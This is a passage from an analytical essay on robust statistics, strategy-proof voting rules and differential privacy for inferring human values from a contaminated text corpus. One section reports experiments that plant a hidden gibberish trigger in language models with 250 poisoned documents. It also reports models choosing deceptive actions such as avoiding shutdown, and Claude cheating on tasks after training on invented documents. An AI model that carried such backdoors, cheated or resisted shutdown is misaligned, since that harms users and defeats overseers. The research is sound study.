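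Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the best achievable error is proportional to ε and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d. Taking the median of each dimension separately, or taking the geometric median, can produce an error proportional to ε√d. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) notes that the dimension-by-dimension median is about as accurate as any estimator when the data are clean, so its weakness appears only under contamination.

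John Tukey's version of the median avoids the extra factor by choosing a point close to the middle of the data in every direction, including diagonal ones. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives its worst shift in two or more dimensions as Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations. This is about 0.28 at 10 per cent contamination, whatever the number of dimensions, but has no limit once contamination reaches one third. Computing Tukey's median is a greater difficulty, because the problem is NP-hard in general and the known shortcuts get worse as dimensions are added.

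In 2016 two groups of researchers found the first methods that are both fast and accurate in many dimensions. One approach, called filtering, relies on the fact that false data can do serious damage only if they err in the same direction. Suppose the false texts in the example all lie 100 from the centre in the same direction, which moves the mean by 10. None of them looks odd individually, because honest authors are also about 100 from the centre. But the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 900, which is easy to detect.

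More generally, if a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ, those points must lie on average δ/ε out in that direction. They therefore add at least ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance. At 10 per cent contamination, moving the mean by 1 adds about 10 to a variance that should be 1. A filter makes use of this as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would show, output the mean.
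3. Otherwise remove some of the points furthest out in that direction, or give them less weight, and start again.

False points in random directions remain in the data, but their effects mostly cancel out. If the honest data have normal-like tails and a known pattern of variation, the error is at most proportional to ε√log(1/ε), which is nearly the best possible. If the only assumption is that the variance in any direction is at most σ², the error is at most proportional to σ√ε. Neither bound grows with d, but the amount of data needed does. In the example, that amount is on the order of d/ε², or a million authors.

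Diakonikolas and Kane stress that a filter can't avoid removing some honest data along with the false. It removes more false points than honest ones, so the estimate improves, but some honest authors no longer influence it.

### When most of the data are false

All these guarantees require an honest majority, which may not exist if AI-written text comes to dominate the web. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows what is still possible without one. It assumes only that a known share α of the data is honest, and α can be well below one half.

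No single estimate can then be reliable, because the false data could be an exact copy of the honest data, shifted to a different place. But the system can output a short list of estimates and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth, which computer scientists call list-decodable learning. This works because false data that resemble the honest data can't bias the estimate much, and false data that differ a great deal form a separate cluster, which gets its own entry on the list.

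Charikar and colleagues achieve an error of roughly σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest and σ² bounds the variance of the honest data. If 10 per cent of the data are honest, their method might return a list of about ten estimates, one of them within a few σ of the truth.

Developers can then use a few trusted data points to select the right entry on the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and estimate that choosing among m candidates takes a number of trusted points proportional to log m. For ten candidates, that could be a handful of people whom the developers interview in person. The number of trusted points can be much smaller than the number of dimensions, which would be far too few to estimate the answer directly. However, the result can't be more accurate than the best entry on the list. *High-Accuracy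 List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the large errors of semi-verified methods to the low accuracy of earlier lists.

This is probably the most useful idea in the field for a flooded corpus, but the trusted people must be a random sample of the honest authors. Volunteers are not a random sample, and neither are authors who wrote before a cutoff date, since their values may differ from those of people alive today. The interviews also concentrate influence. If seven people choose among ten candidates, each has far more power than one of a million authors, and more reason to misstate their values if they know what the interview is for.

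### Sincere minorities

The standard assumptions of robust statistics fit thermometers better than people. If ten thermometers hang in the same room, there is one true temperature, working thermometers give readings scattered around it, and a reading far from the others is probably faulty. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, observes that theoretical work usually assumes a symmetrical distribution and estimates its centre. Rousseeuw defines an outlier as an observation that deviates from the fit suggested by the majority of observations, so someone with unusual values is an outlier even if they are sincere.

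Suppose 900 authors want a weight near 3 for animal welfare and 100 want one near 9. The 100 might be sincere vegans or a single campaigner using 100 names. A rule that uses only positions gives the same output in both cases, so if the output stays near 3 when the 100 are false, it also stays near 3 when they are real. A designer who requires the rule to withstand 10 per cent contamination therefore also prevents any minority smaller than 10 per cent from changing the output much.

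Filtering may be especially likely to remove data from close-knit minorities. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the filter's target as a "conspiracy" of outliers that all err in roughly the same direction. But people who share a religion or a moral outlook also differ from the majority in the same direction on many questions. The filter might therefore remove a thousand Jains, though it would keep a thousand people whose unusual opinions were unrelated. Filtering also requires knowing how much honest data would vary in each direction, which for human values is part of what the system is meant to find out.

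One could reply that a single number cannot represent a minority, contaminated or not, and that the target should be the median of the sincere authors instead of a true value. This answers part of the objection, because the argument about the worst shift of the median needs a true value and a normal distribution only in its last step. At 10 per cent contamination, the output lies between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the sincere authors, whatever the shape of their distribution. At 30 per cent, it lies between about the 29th and 71st. But if opinion is polarised, even a narrow range of percentiles can cover a wide range of positions. With 52 per cent of sincere authors at 2 and 48 per cent at 8, 10 per cent contamination is enough to move the median from 2 to 8.

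A better response is to estimate the whole distribution of values instead of its centre, although contamination still limits how precisely the system can estimate the size of each group. Suppose up to 10 per cent of a corpus is false. If 20 per cent of the corpus supports some view, between 11 and 22 per cent of sincere authors hold it. If 10 per cent supports it, the figure is between zero and 11 per cent, so the data can't establish that any sincere author holds it. The estimated distribution at least includes the minority and shows how uncertain its size is.

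List-decodable learning can serve a similar purpose. Charikar and colleagues apply it to data from several groups by treating each group in turn as the honest data and the rest as false. They can recover the groups, even with additional adversarial data, if the groups' centres are at least about σ/√α apart, where α is now the share of the smallest group. Each entry in the list then describes a community with its own values instead of a rival guess at one truth. Some of these communities may be fake, however. A system that has to act on a single combined view must also decide how much weight to give each community, which brings back the problems of false names and strategic voting.

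The thermometer picture fits quite well when the task is only to infer one author's values from her own writing. Most of her essays, letters and reviews probably scatter around what she values, and a forged letter or a ghostwriter's text is contamination in the ordinary sense. So a system could use robust estimates to work out what each author values, and a different kind of rule to combine the authors. But an author's values may change over her lifetime, so even here an outlying text isn't necessarily false.

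### What researchers have measured in trained models

The effect of a small amount of text on a language model has to be measured by experiment, because a model doesn't take a median of its training texts and nobody has derived a breakdown point for language models.

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They added a fixed number of documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

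This seems to contradict the idea that damage depends on the contaminated share. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another possible explanation is that the share has to be counted separately for each question. The false documents were a tiny part of the corpus, but presumably almost all of the text that contained the phrase. If the same holds for values, a few hundred essays would hardly change a model's view of honesty, which millions of people have written about, but they might have much more effect on its view of an obscure question, such as the treatment of farmed crickets.

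That is speculation, because the experiment did not involve values, and a hidden response to a rare phrase is quite different from a general change of outlook. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether such behaviours survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

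In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what people who write for AI readers plan to do. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what the training text said about AI. For two of the models, they added machine-written documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, giving it a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one, such as avoiding a shutdown.

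| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, on questions the added documents covered | Harmful choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Silverbook's basic idea has some support, and he and his team supplied stories for some of the experiments. The friendly documents had a much larger effect than the hostile ones, and their effect extended to questions nobody had written documents for. Adding them only in the last 1 per cent of initial training, with about a tenth as much text, preserved most of the benefit.

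But Tice and colleagues controlled the training and could add whatever they liked. An outside author would have to supply about 10 billion words to reach 1 per cent of a trillion-word corpus. That would cost around $230,000 at Silverbook's prices, and a company might filter the text out. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether the text's share of the corpus matters or, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, its absolute amount.

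These results are about an AI system's behavior, not its beliefs about what people value. The models were small and the questions simple. The cost of training ruled out repeating each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Whether later training matters more

After a commercial model learns from a large corpus, the company trains it further by rewarding the behaviour it wants. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued before Tice and colleagues' study that this later stage matters much more than the corpus. Its example was Anthropic's model Claude, which seems to share its makers' interest in altruism and animal rights, although most text on the internet comes from people who care less about these things.

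The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude read invented documents that described it as often cheating on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple further training mostly removed the effect. The group expects companies to devote a growing share of their computing power to later training, and considers one more story about AI "a drop in the ocean". A reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from the corpus in situations that the later training didn't cover.

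Tice and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of the group's argument. They gave all their models the same later training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary web text still made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained with friendly documents. But this later training was much lighter than a commercial company's, and its safety examples mostly dealt with other problems, such as toxic language. A company that trained directly against deception might well close the gap.

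Later training can also reverse an effect. The model whose training data included documents about badly behaved AI ended up making fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the reversal isn't reliable, since other ways of adding the same kind of text did leave lasting harm. An author therefore can't safely predict even the direction in which her text will move the finished model.

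If later training does dominate, manipulating the corpus matters less, but only because the corpus has less influence. The company then acts much like the canonical author described earlier. A company could still use such a model to report what people value without making it adopt those values, and the model's information about people would have to come largely from the corpus.

None of these experiments tested that picture. Researchers could test it by training two models on corpora that differ only in a few hundred or a few thousand essays about hens, giving both the same later training, and asking each how much people care about hens.

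## Bounded influence and approximate strategy-proofness

An experiment like that would measure how far a few hundred essays move a finished model. A designer can instead choose a rule in advance that prevents any single author from moving the output by more than a small amount. Authors might still gain by lying, but not by much, so the rule is approximately strategy-proof.

### Deriving the guarantee

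Suppose changing one author's text moves the output by at most δ, whatever the others write, and her satisfaction changes by at most L per unit of movement in the output. Then lying can raise her satisfaction by at most Lδ.

If k authors coordinate, we can treat them as switching from honest texts to false ones one at a time. Each switch moves the output by at most δ, so all k switches move it by at most kδ, and each author gains at most kLδ.

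The simplest rule of this kind takes the mean of reports clipped to the scale, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 10 as 10. One author can change the total by at most 10, so δ is 10/n. With 1,000 authors, δ is 0.01, and 50 colluders can move the output by at most 0.5. The running example has only five authors, so δ is 2, which is a very weak guarantee.

The limit on δ covers every possible text, so it applies to adversarial authors too. The limit on gains also depends on L, which can be large. Suppose an assistant stops recommending eggs from caged hens once the weight on animal welfare reaches 5, and one author cares only about whether it stops. If the output is 4.995, raising it by 0.01 may be enough to give her everything she wants. Her satisfaction jumps at 5, so no finite L describes it.

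### How small the cap can be

A designer can't make δ as small as she likes if the output is to follow the corpus at all. Suppose the output moves by D when all n authors change their minds. If they change one at a time, the output's n moves must add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/n or more.

A rule that outputs 0 when everyone answers 0, and 10 when everyone answers 10, therefore has a δ of at least 10/n. The clipped mean has a δ of exactly 10/n. Averaging the clipped mean with a fixed value of 5 would halve the cap, but then even unanimous authors could not move the output outside the range 2.5 to 7.5.

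The relevant n is the number of authors who write about the question. If only 20 people discuss the treatment of farmed crickets, and the output matches their view when they agree, one of them can sometimes move the output by at least half a point.

The derivation also assumes one report per author. If a system can't check names, it can cap only the influence of each name, so a person's influence is limited only by her share of the names. Suppose 1,000 sincere authors have a mean of 4 and an adversary adds false names that all answer 10. Even though every name stays within its cap, the output is 4.3 with 50 false names, 7 with 1,000, and 9 with 5,000.

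### Influence without an incentive to lie

A rule can be strategy-proof without limiting each author's influence, and vice versa. Suppose the system takes the median of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and five authors answer 0 while five answer 10. An eleventh author can then set the output to any point on the scale by reporting it. But she gains nothing by lying, because answering truthfully already gets her the output she wants.

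With the clipped mean, by contrast, nobody has much influence, but anyone whose view differs from the output has a reason to exaggerate, and the effects can add up. Suppose 600 authors want 3 and 400 want 9. If all are sincere, the mean is 5.4. If everyone exaggerates as far as possible, the first group reports 0, the second reports 10, and the mean is 4. No single exaggeration moves the output by more than 0.003, but together they move it by 1.4. Nobody can then do better by reporting sincerely, because the output is still above 3 and below 9.

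On a single scale, a designer can give each author's influence the smallest possible cap and keep the rule exactly strategy-proof by using the fixed votes described earlier. She places n − 1 of them at equal distances along the scale and takes the median of these and the n reports. One author can then move the output only between two neighbouring numbers among the fixed votes and everyone else's reports, and those numbers are never more than 10/n apart. In the example with eleven authors, the last one can move the output only between about 4.55 and 5.45.

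For the thousand authors, this rule outputs 4 when everybody is sincere, the same number the clipped mean gives after everybody has exaggerated. The designer therefore gets honest reports but not the sincere mean of 5.4. The rule also requires single-peaked preferences and a scale fixed in advance, so she can't use it to choose between unrelated principles.

### Capping probabilities

A choice between two principles, A and B, can't change by a small amount. If all authors switch from A to B one at a time, at some point a single switch must change the winner. Each author's influence can be capped only if the system chooses by lottery, so that one switch slightly changes the probabilities.

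Differential privacy is a cap of this kind. Computer scientists developed it to protect people whose data go into a calculation: if one person's data hardly affect the result, the result reveals little about that person. A lottery rule M is ε-differentially private if, for every output s and any two corpora t and t′ that differ in one author's report,

P(M(t) = s) ≤ e^ε · P(M(t′) = s).

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that people with so little effect on the outcome also have little incentive to lie. If an author's satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, her expected satisfaction is the sum of each output's probability times her satisfaction with it. A lie can multiply each probability, and therefore the sum, by at most e^ε. She therefore gains at most e^ε − 1, which is close to ε when ε is small. A group of k authors can multiply the probabilities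 by at most e^(kε), so each member gains at most e^(kε) − 1.

This bound does not depend on L, so it also covers an author who cares only whether the weight reaches 5. For the clipped mean, the designer can add suitable random noise with an average size of δ/ε. With 1,000 authors and an ε of 0.1, the noise has an average size of 0.1, and no author can change the chance of reaching 5 by more than about five percentage points. Judging lotteries by expected satisfaction treats people as risk neutral, as lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) make explicit.

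For a choice between principles, McSherry and Talwar proposed the exponential mechanism. If the aim is to pick the principle that most authors rank first, it selects each one with a probability proportional to

e^(ε × number of first places / 2).

With a million authors and an ε of 0.01, a principle that leads another by 1,000 first places is about 148 times as likely to win. In a large corpus, the lottery is therefore nearly as decisive as a count unless the result is very close. At this ε, no single author can gain more than about 1 per cent of the difference between her best and worst outcomes.

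The guarantee weakens quickly when people collude or use false names. Fifty colluders might each gain up to 65 per cent, and for a person who controls 5,000 of the million names, the bound is too large to be useful. To limit that person's gain to 1 per cent, the designer would have to reduce ε to about 0.000002. If there were three principles to choose from, a principle that all million authors ranked first would then win only 58 per cent of the time.

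### Authors with almost no reason to tell the truth

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object to the argument because, if no report makes much difference to its author, every strategy is nearly the best one, not only honesty. They add that some lie may even serve its author better than the truth whatever the others report, and lead to a worse result for the designer.

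Suppose 400,000 authors rank A first, 400,000 rank B first, and 200,000 rank C first and B second. With an ε of 0.01, A and B each have about an even chance of winning, and C has almost none. A supporter of C who switches to B raises B's chance by about an eighth of a percentage point. If all 200,000 switch, B is almost certain to win.

This objection is serious for campaigners, who already want to shift the output and may enjoy doing so. It matters less for people who write mainly for other readers. The earlier work on demonstrations showed that an author stays honest if she cares enough about the direct consequences of what she writes. When lying would gain her almost nothing, she only needs to care a little. A columnist who might lose readers by faking her opinions has no reason to fake them for an eighth of a percentage point.

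Nissim and colleagues' own remedy is to add a small direct consequence to what each person reports. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each applicant attends whichever of the two she prefers. If the government picks the pair that pleases people most, an applicant may pretend to like her second choice least, to help her first choice win. Instead, the government usually picks a pair with the exponential mechanism. With a small probability, it picks a pair at random and assigns each applicant to the programme she *said* she preferred, so an applicant who lied might end up in the one she likes less.

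This small risk outweighs the tiny possible gain from lying, so telling the truth is strictly best. When there are many applicants, the random pair lowers average satisfaction only slightly. If satisfaction with the three programmes is 1, ⅔ and ⅓, Nissim and colleagues' formulas for a million applicants set the chance of a random pair at about 2 per cent, and average satisfaction is at most about 0.06 below the best possible.

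To copy this, an AI company would sometimes have to ignore the corpus and give each author a personal assistant that follows the values she expressed, with no way to change it. The company would have to know who the authors are. The threat would also fail to deter the people it is meant to deter, because a campaigner for hens may not much mind how her own assistant behaves if she can change everybody else's.

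### Large populations

Economists often argue that a rule is safe if the incentive to lie disappears as the number of participants grows. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this into an exact condition that weakens strategy-proofness in two ways. First, honesty only has to be approximately optimal, to within any chosen margin once there are enough participants. Second, it only has to be so on average over the others' reports, not for every possible set of reports. The average assumes that the reports are drawn independently from a distribution in which every report is possible, and the condition must hold for every such distribution.

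Azevedo and Budish (2019) use a market as their motivating case. A participant whose bid hardly affects prices takes them as given, so she should have no reason to misstate what she wants. In a corpus, the closest equivalent to a price is the overall balance of opinion.

Counting first places is easy to manipulate in a close contest, but it passes this test because close contests become rarer as the number of independent authors grows. The test therefore rules out fewer manipulable methods than one might hope when the output is one decision for everybody.

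Its assumptions also fit a public corpus badly, because authors copy one another and can see from the existing essays whether a contest is close. And an author who writes under thousands of names isn't a small participant, even in a large corpus. Azevedo and Budish's main analysis treats all participants alike, but their *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (2017) extends it to rules that treat groups differently. A designer could use this extension to treat verified and unverified authors differently.

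### The geometric median

The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the authors' positions, seems a natural way to limit influence when descriptions of values have many dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which every author pulls the output towards her own position with the same force, however far away she is. An author can choose the direction of her pull but can't strengthen it by exaggerating.

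An author who controls only the direction of her pull can still gain from some lies. Suppose an AI system scores two values, and three authors report positions. One is at (0, 0), another is extremely far out along the first scale, and the third wants (0, 4). The output lies where their three equal pulls cancel, which happens only if the pulls point 120 degrees apart. If the third author is honest, the output is about (1.15, 2), at a distance of 2.31 from what she wants. If she reports (0, 6), it moves to about (1.73, 3), at a distance of 2, so honesty leaves her 1.15 times as far from her goal as the lie does.

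El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit in two or more dimensions. Their proof places the other authors close to a line. Moving the output along the line hardly changes the direction of their pulls, so a small force can shift it a long way, but moving it away from the line takes much more force. The outputs one more author can produce therefore form a long, thin ellipse. If she is honest, she pulls straight towards her target, which may not bring the output to the point of the ellipse nearest that target.

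A large ratio can still be a small gain. If her target is far away compared with the size of the ellipse, all the points she can reach are nearly the same distance from it, so a tenfold improvement is possible only when the target is close. Such an improvement might mean moving from a distance of 0.01 to 0.001. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the largest ratios occur only when the target is in a very precise place.

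They also prove a bound for large populations. It depends on how sharply the average distance to the authors curves in different directions around the geometric median. If Λ is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest, then in a large enough population an honest author is, with high probability, at most about

(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

times as far from her goal as she would be with the best lie. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues give this formula for two dimensions, and the Kantorovich inequality extends it to any number.) When opinions spread equally in all directions, Λ is 1 and lying gains nothing in the limit. The factor is 1.25 when Λ is 4, and about 5 when Λ is 100.

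The theorem assumes that the other authors' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, with a finite average distance from the centre. If thousands of people sign the same manifesto, their reports are neither independent nor smoothly distributed. The theorem also doesn't specify how many authors are enough. In a simulation with 500,000 two-dimensional positions and 5,000 manipulators who shared a target, the gain from lying grew as the distribution became more stretched, which is consistent with the formula.

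The bound gets worse if authors care most about the questions that divide them. If Λ is 4 and an author cares three times as much about the polarised scale as about the other, the factor rises from 1.25 to about 3.1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the space before computing the geometric median, so that pulls along polarised dimensions count for less. The right scaling can remove the incentive in the limit, but only for authors who have the same priorities among the dimensions. It isn't known whether a suitable scaling always exists, or how to compute one.

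El-Mhamdi and colleagues also suspect a vicious circle. The most useful lie tends to place an author closer to the line along which the others already disagree. If many authors lie this way, their reports cluster around that line, which strengthens the next author's incentive to do the same. Eventually, people might report only their position on the most polarised question. This is a plausible inference from the proof, not a theorem or an experimental result. If it happened in a corpus, an AI system could conclude that people care about little besides their main political quarrel.

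### Learning from human feedback

The paid labellers whose comparisons train AI models can also try to shift the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if labellers compare answers strategically. In the paper's model, each labeller values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The system estimates her weights from her comparisons and tries to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction.

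They show that one strategic labeller can ruin the result of a method that maximises estimated total welfare. In a version of their example, 101 labellers may report weights of up to 10. A hundred of them give animal welfare a weight of 0.1 and care about nothing else. The last labeller gives savings a weight of 1. The first answer scores almost 1 on animal welfare. The second answer scores 0.01 on savings, and its score on neat formatting, which nobody values, is very slightly higher than the first answer's score on animal welfare.

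If everyone is honest, the system picks the first answer, which is worth about 10 to the labellers in total. But if the labeller who cares about savings claims to give formatting a weight of 10, the second answer narrowly wins, even though it is worth only 0.01 to her and nothing to anyone else. The limit of 10 gives no protection here because it is as large as the other hundred labellers' weights combined. A limit on reports protects the output only if it is small compared with everyone else's combined weight.

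Avoiding this problem completely also severely limits the total welfare a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare when there are k labellers. For methods without randomness, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and considers the case where the output always follows one labeller. Suppose her favourite answer is worthless to everyone else, while her second choice is worth almost as much to her and is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer worth 1 in total when another is worth nearly k.

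The proof for methods that choose at random has a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Gibbard's theorem on lotteries as saying that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. But the theorem, as described earlier, also allows rules that depend on one person's ranking without always picking her first choice. For example, the system could draw a labeller at random and toss a coin between her two favourite answers. She can't gain by lying, because telling the truth puts her two favourites in the coin toss. In the proof's hard case, every labeller has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The coin toss selects the shared answer half the time, so it achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

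A harder case closes the gap. Suppose each labeller has 99 favourites that nobody else likes, and all of them share a hundredth choice that they value almost as highly. Under any strategy-proof rule that follows one person's ranking, moving an answer down that ranking can't raise its chance of winning. The hundredth place therefore gets at most a one in a hundred chance, averaged over all the ways of assigning answers to places. So for at least one assignment, the shared answer has at most that chance of winning, and every other answer pleases only one labeller. Replacing 100 with larger numbers brings the guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/k, so the ceiling holds for lotteries too if there are enough possible answers.

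Random dictatorship reaches this ceiling if no answer has negative value for anyone, since each labeller gets her favourite with probability 1/k. Real preferences may be much less adverse than the worst case, as in the kidney and food donation data discussed earlier.

### The pessimistic median

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption. The averages that a model can achieve on the various features must form a box, so that it can raise or lower each one without affecting the others. Their method then works as follows:

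1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her comparisons, and draw a region around the estimate that probably contains her true weights.
2. Consider every way of choosing one set of weights from each labeller's region, and take the median weight on each feature.
3. Choose the model that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the right one.

If the system had the exact reported weights, nobody could gain by lying. When the possible models form a box, meaning each feature can vary independently within fixed limits, the best model sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. A labeller who likes a feature can therefore only hurt herself by claiming to dislike it. Exaggerating how much she likes it does no harm and can help the system get the sign right.

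The system has to estimate the weights, and estimation errors can change a sign, so the method is only approximately strategy-proof. With high probability, a labeller's gain from lying is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when her comparisons reveal less about some of the features. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons per labeller.

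The bound on lost welfare is roughly proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The second term is also multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best model. For 1,000 labellers and ten features, k√(d/n) falls below 1 only when each labeller makes more than 10 million comparisons. The factor of k may be an artefact of the proof, because a median never moves by more than the largest change in any of the numbers it is based on.

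The other term has a deeper problem. It is supposed to shrink to zero as labellers are added, but this requires the median weight to approach the mean weight, which happens for symmetrical distributions but not in general. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so average satisfaction is highest when the model has as much of the feature as possible. The median is −1, so the method chooses a model with as little of the feature as possible, and adding more labellers doesn't help. The method is still approximately strategy-proof, but it doesn't approach the best model, contrary to what Kleine Buening and colleagues claim.

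The box assumption is also doubtful for many values, because a model can't always become both more candid and more discreet, and it can't give every cause a larger share of its attention.

### When the labellers are unknown authors

Most of the conditions these guarantees depend on no longer hold when values are inferred from a corpus instead of from labellers. A labeller can't affect κ by lying, because the company chooses which pairs of answers she compares, but an author chooses her own subjects. Someone who writes only about bicycle repair reveals almost nothing about her views on privacy, so the region around her estimated weights is very large. A campaigner can write at length about the one feature she wants to change and say nothing about the rest.

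The model of lying is also narrower. A strategic labeller answers as a person with different weights would, and the system receives the same kind of data from her as from everyone else. An author can also misdescribe facts, imitate other people or exploit weaknesses in how the system reads text. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the labellers represent the population the model is meant to serve. A company can try to recruit such a group, but the people who write publicly about a moral question are self-selected.

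Above all, the company knows how many labellers there are and which comparisons each one made, but it doesn't know how many authors a corpus has or who wrote what. If 520 of 1,000 authors dislike a feature and 480 like it, 41 false names are enough to reverse the sign of the median weight, and with it the model's behaviour on that feature.
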